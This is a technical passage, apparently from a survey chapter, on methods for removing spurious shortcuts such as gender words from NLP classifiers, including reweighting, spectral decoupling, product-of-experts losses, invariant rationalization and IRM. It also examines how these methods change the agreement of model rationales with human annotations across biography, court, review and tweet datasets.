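A classifier relies on "she" because the word lowers its training loss. Changing the training examples, or how much each one counts, can remove that advantage. This is simpler than adversarial training, which uses a second network to find the spurious attribute inside the model. In both approaches, any benefit to the rationales is a side effect.

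### Changing the examples

Brandl and colleagues trained on medical biographies that include 1,486 female and 152 male nurses, and 190 female and 1,090 male surgeons. Oversampling repeats the smaller group's biographies within each occupation until both groups are the same size, so each male nurse appears about ten times. Gender alone then no longer predicts the occupation. But the data still contain only 152 male nurses, and a large network may memorise them. Downsampling discards biographies from the larger group, which avoids the repetition but leaves less training data.

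Neutralisation edits the texts. Brandl and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they", "Mr" and "Mrs" with "Mx", and personal names with a placeholder. This method requires a list of words to replace, and other words can still act as proxies for gender. For the court cases, Brandl and colleagues saw no straightforward way to neutralise the accused state, because the names of places and organisations can reveal it.

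Group-robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, changes the weights. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss of model θ on group g)

A group gets more weight while its loss is high. Brandl and colleagues combined this weighting with oversampling to balance every batch. Both methods need a group label for each training example.

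### Penalising confident predictions

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proposed spectral decoupling, which needs no group labels, to address a problem with the cross-entropy loss. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let ŷ be the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to ŷ has size 1 / (1 + exp(yŷ)), so it shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

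In the earlier invented biography of a nurse, which contains the words "she" and "patient support", the gradient is 0.5 when the logit is 0. If the model learns "she" first and the word raises the logit to 3, the gradient falls to 0.047. Less than a tenth of the original signal then remains for learning "patient support".

The researchers prove that, in a simplified network with two interacting features, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the other. They also demonstrate the effect on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift in the points allowed a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and ordinary weight decay did not restore the curved boundary.

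Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

L = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ²

With λ = 0.1, an example's loss is lowest at a logit of about 1.6, or a probability of 0.84. Increasing the weight on "she" beyond that point would raise the loss. According to the researchers' analysis, the penalty also removes the interaction by which one feature holds back the learning of another. With the penalty, the same network learned the curved boundary.

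However, the penalty applies to every strong feature, whether or not it is spurious. If "surgery" is the dominant word in a surgeon's biography, the penalty reduces its influence too and spreads the credit over weaker words, which an annotator may not have marked.

### Training against a model that knows only the bias

Another group of methods uses a deliberately weak model to find the easy examples. Most of this work concerns natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or neither. Although it should fail at this task, a model that reads only the hypothesis often succeeds because negation words are common in contradictions. Its success on an example therefore suggests that a shortcut works there.

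Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train a weak model alongside the main one. Let b_k be the weak model's probability for label k, p_k the main model's, and y the correct label. A product of experts multiplies the two sets of probabilities and trains the main model on the result:

L = −log( b_y p_y / Σ_k b_k p_k )

If the weak model already gives the right answer with confidence, the product is right too, and the main model has little to gain from the example. The debiased focal loss reduces the example's weight directly:

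L = −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y

The exponent γ controls how sharply the weight falls, and a value of 0 gives the ordinary loss. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. In both methods, they stop the weak model's own loss from updating any encoder the two models share, and they remove the weak model after training.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, object that a model which nearly ignores the easy examples can't learn what is useful in them. Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but makes the target less certain. They first train an ordinary "teacher" model and then flatten its probabilities t_k according to how well the weak model did:

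s_k = t_k^(1 − b_y) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − b_y)

L = −Σ_k s_k log p_k

When b_y is 0 the teacher's probabilities stay as they were. As b_y approaches 1, they approach an even split between the labels.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A classifier chooses between "nurse" and "surgeon", and the weak model has learned only gender words. It gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 for a female nurse and 0.1 for a male nurse. The main model gives 0.7 for both, and the teacher gives 0.98 for both. Under the ordinary loss, each biography has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The product of experts gives the female nurse a combined probability of 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.955, so her loss falls to 0.047, while the male nurse's rises to 1.580. With γ = 2, the focal loss multiplies the female nurse's loss by 0.01 and the male nurse's by 0.81. Confidence regularisation lowers the target from 0.98 to 0.60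 for the female nurse and to 0.97 for the male nurse.

The table shows how strongly each biography pushes the main model's logit towards "nurse", measured as the slope of the loss with its sign reversed.

| | Female nurse | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Product of experts | 0.045 | 0.794 |
| Debiased focal loss | 0.003 | 0.243 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.104 | 0.271 |

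The negative number means that the main model's confidence in the female nurse, 0.7, is already above its target. With the real counts of 1,486 women and 152 men, male nurses would supply 9% of the total push under the ordinary loss, 64% under the product of experts and 89% under the focal loss. "She" doesn't help the model identify a male nurse, so the model has to learn to use "nursing" or "patient support". It could also learn to use something irrelevant that male nurses happen to share, since none of these losses specifies what should replace "she".

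These methods make predictions more robust. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested fact-checking models on a set of claims designed so that the answer can't be predicted from the claim alone. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% with the product of experts and to 64.0% with the focal loss, although the focal loss lowered accuracy on ordinary data by three points. Utama and colleagues used HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with many words in common, where a model that relies on this overlap wrongly concludes that the second sentence follows from the first. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% without lowering it on ordinary data.

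Both of these versions require knowing the bias in advance. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, adapted the focal loss for data with no recorded demographic attribute. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict whether the main model will get an example right, and the loss gives less weight to examples where success is predictable. The method assumes that easy examples are biased, which is risky because some are easy for legitimate reasons, such as a biography that mentions a nursing degree.

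### Biographies: fairer training, slightly worse rationales

Brandl and colleagues compared five of these methods: oversampling, neutralisation, GroupDRO, spectral decoupling and the *BLIND* form of the focal loss. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8,000 biographies and used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the most relevant words. They also trained three select-then-predict models, which choose a fixed number of words. The basic one follows Lei and colleagues. The "three-player" version adds an adversary that tries to predict the label from the words the extractor left out, which encourages the extractor to select all the useful words. The "rationale-to-attention" version adds a second predictor that reads the whole text with soft weights on the words, and training keeps the two predictors' performance close.

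*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) provides the human rationales, which cover 100 biographies. Agreement is recall at k, where k is the number of words the annotators marked. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations over three training runs, which the researchers chose from five by validation performance. They report sufficiency so that higher is better.

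| | Macro-F1 | Gap between genders | Sufficiency | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.1 | 2.0 | 88.5 | 52.0 ± 1.7 |
| Oversampling | 87.8 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 47.8 ± 2.5 |
| Neutralised words | 87.8 | 4.2 | 88.0 | 48.7 ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | 87.6 | 2.2 | 88.4 | 48.8 ± 0.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 87.9 | 1.0 | 88.5 | 49.4 ± 3.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 87.6 | 1.9 | 87.3 | 45.5 ± 2.4 |
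| Basic extractor | 85.3 | 1.7 | 78.1 | 45.7 ± 4.0 |
| Three-player extractor | 86.4 | 3.1 | 79.6 | 44.3 ± 2.9 |
| Rationale-to-attention | 86.1 | 3.0 | 82.9 | 50.7 ± 7.4 |

All five fairness methods lowered agreement with the annotators, and only spectral decoupling clearly narrowed the gap between genders. Most of the drops are small. Annotators marked about eight words per biography when Eberle and colleagues asked them only to justify the occupation, so a fall from 52.0 to 48.8 would be about a quarter of a word. The five drops are also weaker evidence together than they seem, because all are measured against the same baseline. If that baseline scored unusually high on these 100 biographies by chance, every method would look worse beside it. The drop for focal loss is the hardest to dismiss, at 6.5 points below ordinary training. Focal loss is also the method most likely to down-weight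 biographies that are easy for good reasons, which may explain the drop, though nobody has tested this.

The annotations are rather uncertain. Eberle and colleagues asked some annotators to justify the occupation and others to justify it against an alternative, such as "surgeon" rather than "physician". Chance-corrected agreement between the two sets of rationales ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 across occupations and was lowest for physicians, whose biographies contain few obvious keywords.

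The methods may have failed to remove the reliance on gender, but leftover gender information cannot be the whole explanation. Brandl and colleagues froze each trained encoder and fitted a new classifier to predict gender from it, using biographies from five non-medical occupations. The classifier's accuracy was 93.2% after ordinary training, 65.4% after neutralisation, and between 96.0% and 98.2% after every other method. But neutralisation also lowered agreement with the annotators, to 48.7, and left the widest gap between genders.

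A likelier explanation is that these biographies had few bad rationales to fix. They are full of words such as "surgery" and "nursing", and a classifier that scores 88.1 with a two-point gap between genders probably rarely relies on "she". Removing such a minor shortcut would improve the rationales little, and the new training procedure would still have side effects.

### When gender really is the shortcut

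Brandl and colleagues also built a training set in which all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men, so a model could rule out several occupations from gender alone. They then tested the models on biographies of both genders. The test does not include oversampling, presumably because the training set had no examples such as male nurses to duplicate. The table gives F1 scores.

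| | All men | All women | Male nurses | Female surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.9 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Neutralised words | 81.7 | 82.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 |
| GroupDRO | 53.5 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 48.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| Debiased focal loss | 45.7 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 |

Only neutralisation worked. Reweighting can make rare examples count for more, but it can't add missing ones, and this training set had no examples in which relying on "she" led to a mistake for reweighting to magnify.

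The words with the highest relevance scores match the predictions. After ordinary training, "Mrs" and "she" were among the strongest evidence for female nurses, and "he" counted against male ones. These words remained after GroupDRO, spectral decoupling and the focal loss, though spectral decoupling gave them smaller scores. After neutralisation, the top words for female nurses were "nurse", "nursing", "nurses" and "rn" (registered nurse). Because the test texts were edited too, "she" could not appear in a rationale, so the list alone is weak evidence that the model changed. But the score for male nurses rose from zero to 61.5, which shows that the model had also changed how it made its decisions. Brandl and colleagues do not report agreement with annotators for this experiment, where an improvement would have been easiest to see.

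When they instead downsampled the data so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, training with an ordinary loss did well. The gap between genders was 0.8 points, and male nurses scored 76.9. Overall scores were about three points lower than with the full data, probably because the training set was smaller.

Changing the words themselves also had the clearest effect on hate speech classifiers. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured how far a prediction moves when someone swaps the identity words in a comment, for example "black" for "white". In BERT models trained on comments about race, the average movement was 3.17 points. Adding copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped cut it to 0.50, while balancing the groups raised it to 3.79. However, the swapped copies nearly doubled the gap between racial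 groups in how often the models missed toxic comments, and no method improved every measure of fairness.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether explanations can identify the fairest of several ordinary and debiased models. They ranked the models by how much relevance each gave to identity words on a validation set. None of their explanation methods consistently matched the simpler procedure of swapping the words and measuring the change. Wang and colleagues suspect that debiasing alters the attributions as well as the behaviour, so scores for a word such as "she" are not directly comparable between models. The same caution applies to any comparison of rationales before and after debiasing.

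### Court cases: a small gain

The second dataset in Brandl and colleagues' study has 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case concerns one of five articles, and the model predicts which. The protected attribute is whether the accused state is in Eastern Europe, and the rationales consist of paragraphs.

| | Macro-F1 | Gap between groups of states | Sufficiency | Agreement with annotation |
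|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.5 | 0.2 | 77.4 | 48.8 ± 0.2 |
| Oversampling | 83.9 | 2.5 | 77.0 | 50.5 ± 0.4 |
| GroupDRO | 83.9 | 3.0 | 77.9 | 49.8 ± 0.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 84.9 | 2.9 | 78.8 | 49.9 ± 0.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | 84.3 | 0.5 | 78.2 | 49.2 ± 1.6 |
| Basic extractor | 81.8 | 0.6 | 73.2 | 57.1 ± 0.7 |
| Three-player extractor | 83.1 | 2.5 | 73.3 | 54.0 ± 1.0 |
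| Rationale-to-attention | 82.8 | 0.8 | 74.5 | 50.9 ± 0.3 |

Here every fairness method raised agreement, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. All the gains except that of the focal loss were larger than the variation between training runs. The gap between the two groups of states was almost zero to begin with, and none of the methods narrowed it, although spectral decoupling and the focal loss improved the scores for both groups.

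The gains in rationale quality also don't correspond to how much information about the attribute a method removes from the encoder. After ordinary training, a classifier fitted to the frozen encoder could predict the group of states with 75.0% accuracy. The focal loss reduced this accuracy the most, to 63.0%, but improved the rationales least. GroupDRO increased it to 76.2% and improved the rationales more. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and the quality of explanations are independent. The evidence, from eight methods and two datasets, supports the weaker claim that improving one doesn't reliably improve the other.

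Changing how the rationale is selected mattered more than debiasing. The basic extractor gained 8.3 points in agreement on the court cases, but on the biographies all three extractors scored lower than they did with ordinary training.

The extractors' sufficiency scores are 3 to 10 points lower than with ordinary training. Brandl and colleagues computed every score with the same separate classifier, a large RoBERTa, so the scores measure only how informative the selected words are to that classifier. The lower scores therefore don't show that the extractors produce less faithful rationales.

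For a biased model, the score can even favour an unfaithful explanation over a faithful one. If a classifier identifies nurses by the word "she", a reference model that does not use gender would give a bad score to the faithful rationale and a good score to an explanation that wrongly credited "nursing". The sufficiency columns are therefore not evidence that debiasing harmed faithfulness or left it unchanged.

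### Why the two court studies seem to disagree

T.Y.S.S and colleagues used data from the same court and reached a much more positive conclusion. Combining adversarial training with deleting paragraph numbers raised agreement with experts by 3.6 to 5.9 points. The two studies differ in at least four ways, and neither was designed to separate the effects of those differences.

The two studies probably differ most in what they removed. In their adversarial study, T.Y.S.S and colleagues targeted paragraph numbers, text length and stock words as well as the accused state. Hiding the state alone gained them only 0.5 to 1.8 points over the model without paragraph numbers, almost exactly the range Brandl and colleagues found in their fairness study. The two studies roughly agree on nationality, and most of the additional gain in the adversarial study came from removing quirks of the documents that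 Brandl and colleagues did not try to remove.

Brandl and colleagues' choice of cases made some of those quirks irrelevant. They used cases with a violation of one particular article, and the model only has to identify that article. The word "represented", which gave away the inadmissible cases in one of the adversarial study's datasets, cannot help it do that. Even the accused state is a weak clue in their data, because Eastern European states account for 80% to 88% of the cases under four of the five articles. The exception is the right to private life, at 55%. But T.Y.S.S and colleagues also gained 5.8 points in predicting the alleged articles, a task that uses only admissible cases, so the inadmissible ones cannot explain all of their gains.

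The annotations differ as well. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) published two kinds for this court. For the "gold" rationales, a legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. T.Y.S.S and colleagues used these for three of their four tasks. For the "silver" rationales, a program searched each judgment for references such as "see paragraphs 2 and 4" and collected the paragraphs the judges had cited. The only court rationales Brandl and colleagues describe are silver. Judges can cite a paragraph for many reasons, so silver rationales are a noisier standard than an expert's marking, and a model's agreement with one kind could improve without improving with the other.

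The last difference is the attribution method. T.Y.S.S and colleagues used Integrated Gradients and corrected for paragraph length, whereas Brandl and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation on a different network. This choice can matter a great deal. For the native-language classifiers in the previous section, attention weights and gradients produced conflicting explanations of the same debiased model. Applying both kinds of debiasing to the same cases, with the same annotations and attribution method, would show which of these differences matters most.

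### A bias can become easier to read

Methods that train against a weak model can also make a bias easier to detect in the main model's internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether models that resist a bias also stop representing it. They debiased BERT with the product of experts, the focal loss and confidence regularisation, using several kinds of weak model. Then they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to detect the bias from BERT's internal vector.

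A model with the subsequence bias predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis that appears word for word inside it. For example, it predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced", which is wrong because the doctor danced. The probe had to predict from the vector whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise.

Accuracy alone can flatter a probe, because a probe with enough data may get there even when the information is hard to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression. They calculated how many bits it takes to transmit all the probe's labels without the vectors, and divided this by the number of bits needed when the probe learns from the vectors along the way:

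C = L_uniform / L_online

A value of 1 means the vectors are no help, and higher values mean the bias is easier to read from them. The table shows results for models trained on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. "Overlap" is the related bias of assuming that a hypothesis follows if all its words occur in the premise. The accuracies are percentages on HANS pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

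| | Subsequence, accuracy | Subsequence, compression | Overlap, accuracy | Overlap, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.5 | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 |
| Product of experts, weak model given overlap features | 17.4 | 4.2 | 65.3 | 4.0 |
| Confidence regularisation, weak model trained on little data | 18.4 | 4.3 | 53.2 | 4.6 |
| Focal loss, weak model given overlap features | 28.4 | 4.4 | 67.4 | 4.0 |
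| Focal loss, very small weak model | 57.6 | 4.7 | 74.0 | 4.9 |

Subsequences were easiest to detect in the vector of the model that was most robust on them. Raising γ in the focal loss, which strengthens the debiasing, made both biases easier to detect. Other linguistic properties, such as tense or the number of the subject, were about as easy to detect as after ordinary training, so the vectors had not become easier to read in general.

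The pattern has exceptions. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of bias and dataset (0.29 to 0.76), but negatively correlated for negation words on MultiNLI (−0.26). Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, another inference dataset, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the hard overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%, while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

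The gender probe in Brandl and colleagues' study is a partial replication that tests a social bias. Four of their five methods, all except the one that removed the words from the text, made gender easier to predict from the encoder. Brandl and colleagues measured accuracy rather than compression. Most of their methods did not use a weak model, so the effect may not be specific to training with one.

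The cause is unclear, but a model may have to detect a shortcut in order to discount it. To avoid an error on "The actor danced", for example, it helps to detect that the words match and then check the grammar more carefully.

This finding is less worrying for rationales because a probe can detect information that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, one for evidence of nursing and one for gender, and the occupation classifier gives the gender number a weight of zero. A probe could read gender perfectly, but "she" would contribute nothing to the prediction as long as it didn't affect the nursing number. A faithful rationale includes only what the classifier used, so it would leave "she" out. Mendelson and Belinkov did not measure rationales, so their results don't show that debiasing made them worse.

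The finding does undermine the inference that a model with good predictions has an encoder free of bias. A new classifier placed on top of a debiased encoder may use the old shortcut again, and its rationales would then point to that shortcut. In a select-then-predict model built on such an encoder, the extractor could use bias that remains readable in the encoder to decide which words to pass on, and those words might not include the one that revealed the bias. A probe can't detect either problem because it shows only what information is available to the model. Finding out what the model uses requires changing the input or planting a known shortcut, which a later section covers.

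## Selecting rationales that predict equally well across environments

Adversarial training and reweighting change the classifier, which may or may not improve its rationales. Invariant rationalization (InvRat), introduced by Chang and colleagues, builds the debiasing into the extractor. It keeps the select-then-predict design but changes the rule for choosing a rationale. The usual maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion requires only that the rationale predict the label well. InvRat also requires it to predict the label in the same way in every environment, where an environment is a known subset of the data, such as the reviews of one brand of beer.

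### Three features that predict equally well

Suppose a model has to find the evidence for a beer's smell score Y in a review with three binary features. X₁ is what the reviewer wrote about the smell, which determines the score. X₂ is the closing verdict, which depends on the score. X₃ is the sentence about palate, which has no direct link to the score but correlates with the other two.

In Chang and colleagues' example, X₁ is 1 in half of all reviews, and Y matches X₁ with probability 0.9. X₂ matches Y with probability 0.9. X₃ copies X₁ and X₂ when they agree and takes either value with equal probability when they differ, so it matches Y with probability 0.81 + (0.5 × 0.18) = 0.9. All three features predict the score equally well, so MMI does not favor the cause.

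A second environment, perhaps a brand with a better smell, differs only in that X₁ is 1 in 60% of reviews. The table shows how often each feature predicts the score correctly.

| | First environment | Second environment, feature is 1 | Second environment, feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (cause) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X₂ (effect) | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| X₃ (correlate) | 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.883 |

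Only the cause still predicts the smell score with the same probability. High scores are now more common (58% of reviews rather than 50%), and this base rate affects the probability of a high score given its effect, a good verdict. By Bayes' rule, that probability is now (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.926.

Training on a mixture of the two environments would not help. With equal amounts of data from each, the uncertainty H(Y | Z) is 0.3251 nats for the cause and 0.3239 nats for the effect, the closing verdict, so MMI would choose the verdict. Training therefore needs labels that show which environment each review came from.

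### The constraint and the three networks

InvRat keeps the MMI objective and adds one condition:

Y ⊥ E | Z

E is the environment, and the condition means that the label Y is independent of the environment given the rationale Z. Someone who has read the rationale learns nothing more about the label from being told the environment. In terms of entropy, the condition is

H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

Extra information cannot increase entropy on average, so the left side is never larger than the right. Training therefore only has to close the gap between them, and InvRat estimates this gap with two predictors. Both receive the rationale, but only one receives the environment as well. If L_i is the loss of the predictor without the environment and L_e the loss of the one with it, the extractor minimises

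L_i + λ h(L_i − L_e)

plus the usual penalties on length and scattered words. Here h is an increasing function, such as h(t) = t or h(t) = max(0, t), and λ sets the strength of the constraint.

One training step has four parts:

1. The extractor reads a batch of texts and selects a rationale from each.
2. The predictor without the environment predicts the labels from the rationales, and its weights change to lower L_i.
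3. The predictor with the environment does the same using the rationales and the environment labels, and its weights change to lower L_e.
4. The extractor's weights change to lower its own objective, so it moves away from words that are more useful to the predictor that knows the environment.

The extractor cooperates with the first predictor and competes with the second. In practice, each network may take several training steps before the next one is updated.

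In the film-review experiment described below, a comma at the start of a review signals a positive review with 90% reliability in one environment and 70% in the other. Without the environment, a predictor can only treat the comma as 80% reliable, which gives a loss of 0.500. With the environment, the average loss is 0.468. Suppose that a phrase in the review predicts the label with 75% reliability in both environments, so its loss is 0.562 with or without the environment. MMI selects the comma because its loss is lower. With h(t) = t and λ = 10, the penalty on the gap between the two losses raises the comma's total to about 0.82, while the phrase's total stays at 0.562, so the extractor selects the phrase. With λ below about 1.9, it would still select the comma.

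The gap can be much smaller than this. For the closing verdict in the three-feature example, it is about 0.001, which random variation in training could easily hide. The second predictor also has to be well trained, because if it hasn't learned to use the environment, the gap appears to be zero and the extractor is not penalized.

InvRat is less strict than gradient reversal, which is designed to remove every trace of an attribute. An InvRat rationale may reveal the environment, as long as knowing the environment does not improve the prediction. If the environments were men's and women's biographies, "registered nurse" could stay in the rationale even though it suggests that the subject is a woman, provided it indicated nursing equally well for both.

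### The minimax theorem

Chang and colleagues also prove that the cause is the safest rationale when the test environment is unknown. An adversary chooses how X₁ is distributed there (π₁), how X₂ depends on X₁ and Y (π₂), and how X₃ depends on X₁ and X₂ (π₃). The adversary cannot change how Y depends on X₁. Then Z = X₁ solves

min over Z of max over π₁, π₂, π₃ of L_test(Z)

where Z can be any combination of the three features. The theorem assumes that the data follow the causal structure of the example, that there is enough training data, and that the predictor does not receive the environment. The predictor must also be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training must reach the global optimum.

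In the proof, the adversary can always choose an environment where X₂ and X₃ carry no information about the label. No rationale can then have a lower loss than X₁ alone, and changing X₂ and X₃ cannot raise the loss of X₁. In the three-feature example, the loss of a predictor that relies on the closing verdict would rise from 0.325 to 1.204 if the verdict became random.

This is a good reason to want the cause as the rationale, but it does not show that the three networks will find it. The proof never uses the differences between training environments, which the method depends on in practice.

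### Film reviews with a planted cue

To test whether InvRat avoids a known spurious feature, Chang and colleagues planted one in IMDB film reviews. They split the 25,000 training reviews into two environments and added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review. Positive reviews got a comma and negative ones a full stop with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. In the test reviews these probabilities were 0.1 and 0.3, so a model that relied on the punctuation would usually predict the wrong label.

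| | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Rationales containing the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic extractor (MMI) | 78.90 | 72.25 | 78.24% |
| InvRat | 86.65 | 87.05 | 0.00% |
| Classifier given the full text | 82.90 | 78.00 | 100% |

InvRat never selected the punctuation cue, and its test accuracy was nine points higher than that of a classifier that read the whole review. The researchers left out the three-player extractor because its adversary, which reads the unselected words, would lead the extractor to include the punctuation in the rationale.

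The researchers tuned the models on validation reviews with random punctuation, so selecting settings by validation accuracy already favoured those that ignored the cue. This made the task easier than usual, because someone who did not know the spurious feature would struggle to build such a validation set.

### Beer reviews

The beer reviews are a harder test because the misleading text occurs naturally. To create environments, Chang and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the rating for one aspect, such as aroma, from the ratings for the others, leaving out the overall score. A small error means that the ratings are strongly correlated. They drew two training environments of 5,000 reviews each, one from roughly the quarter of reviews with the smallest errors and the other from the next quarter. They drew the validation set from the half with the largest errors, where the correlations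 are weakest.

Each extractor selected one unbroken span of 10, 20 or 30 words. The researchers compared the spans with about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence discusses. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Aspect and length | Basic extractor | Three-player extractor | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 words | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance, 20 words | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
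| Appearance, 30 words | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma, 10 words | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma, 20 words | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma, 30 words | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate, 10 words | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate, 20 words | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate, 30 words | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

InvRat scored highest in eight of the nine settings, with the largest gains on appearance. For appearance at 30 words, its F1 was at least twice as high as the other two models', a difference not visible in validation accuracy, which was between 80% and 83% for all three. Crowd workers who saw only the selected words were also best at guessing which aspect the words described when InvRat had selected them.

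InvRat's rationales still included many wrong words. Ten-word spans have low F1 scores partly because they are too short to cover all the marked text, but only about half of the words InvRat chose for appearance at that length were in the marked sentences. For palate at 30 words, the share was 27%.

A later comparison in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is less favourable to InvRat. It reproduces earlier results for InvRat and the basic extractor on correlated beer reviews, with rationales covering 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. InvRat beat the basic extractor in seven of nine settings but did worse on aroma at the two longer lengths, scoring 37.5 against 43.5 and 33.8 against 36.4. Its advantage on appearance remained large, at 12.6 to 22.9 points.

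All of these beer results measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Toxic tweets

*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applies InvRat to 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. Ordinary classifiers often flag harmless tweets that mention a minority, contain a swear word or use African American English.

The dataset did not record these attributes, so the researchers inferred them. For the lexical version of InvRat, they used a word list to sort tweets by whether they contained inoffensive identity words (such as "gay" or "Muslim"), offensive identity words, other swear words, or none of these. For the dialect version, a topic model assigned each tweet to African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic English or another dialect. These categories served as the environments. All three networks were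 RoBERTa encoders, and training took about nine hours rather than two.

The table shows the percentage of harmless tweets that each model flagged as toxic. "Words deleted" is a baseline that removes everything on the word list before training and testing.

| | Overall F1 | Inoffensive identity words | Offensive identity words | Swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
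| Words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| InvRat, lexical | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| InvRat, dialect | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Both versions cut false positives on inoffensive identity words by more than half, whereas deleting those words more than doubled the false positives. The dialect version matched or beat the lexical one on every measure, including the three that concern words. The lexical version made more mistakes on African American English than a model with ordinary training, so protecting one group of authors can harm another.

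There are reasons to discount these gains somewhat. On tweets with inoffensive identity words, F1 fell from 90.1 to between 85 and 86 even though false positives also fell, so the models must have missed more of the toxic tweets. The researchers also chose InvRat's training checkpoints for a low false-positive rate, and they describe doing so only for InvRat. The column for offensive identity words probably covers very few tweets. Its scores fit steps of one fourteenth, which would mean that it includes only 14 harmless tweets and that the models improved on between one and two of them.

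Chuang and colleagues show some rationales but don't score them for faithfulness or agreement with human annotations. In three harmless tweets that the ordinary model flagged, the extractor left out words such as "bullshit" and "#sexlife" and selected "keeps", "blame" and "have". This corrected the predictions, but few people would call "keeps" evidence that a tweet is harmless. In two toxic tweets, the extractor also left out the offensive words, and the model missed the toxicity.

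For obviously harmless tweets, the extractor often selected nothing. The researchers suggest that no harmless word predicts the label consistently across environments. But the predictor can then learn that an empty rationale means "harmless", in which case the extractor would determine the label without selecting any words to explain it. A later section covers signals of this kind.

### When the environments do not expose the shortcut

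InvRat can reject a spurious feature only if its relation to the label changes between environments. If the comma had been 90% reliable in both halves of the film reviews, knowing the environment would not have helped the second predictor. The gap would have been zero, and the extractor would have kept the comma.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured this dependence for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method from which InvRat takes its principle. IRM has no extractor. It trains a classifier Φ to minimise

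Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(wΦ) at w = 1‖² ]

where Rᵉ is the loss in environment e. The penalty is positive whenever scaling the classifier's outputs up or down would lower the loss in one of the environments. A shortcut that is more reliable in one environment than another causes this, because no single level of confidence suits both.

The researchers planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, then reversed them at test time. When a shortcut was equally reliable in both training environments, IRM behaved like ordinary training. A small difference in reliability was often enough for IRM to start working, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. In the main experiments, IRM raised test accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 points and lowered accuracy on data that resembled the training set by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

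IRM also worked when the shortcut was a natural one, gender. Grunenwald and colleagues took ten pairs of occupations from *Bias in Bios* and built environments in which gender matched the stereotype for 99% or 80% of people. When they reversed the pattern in the test data, average accuracy was 78.8% with IRM and 43.4% with ordinary training. IRM had more difficulty with shortcuts that carry meaning. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly in positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

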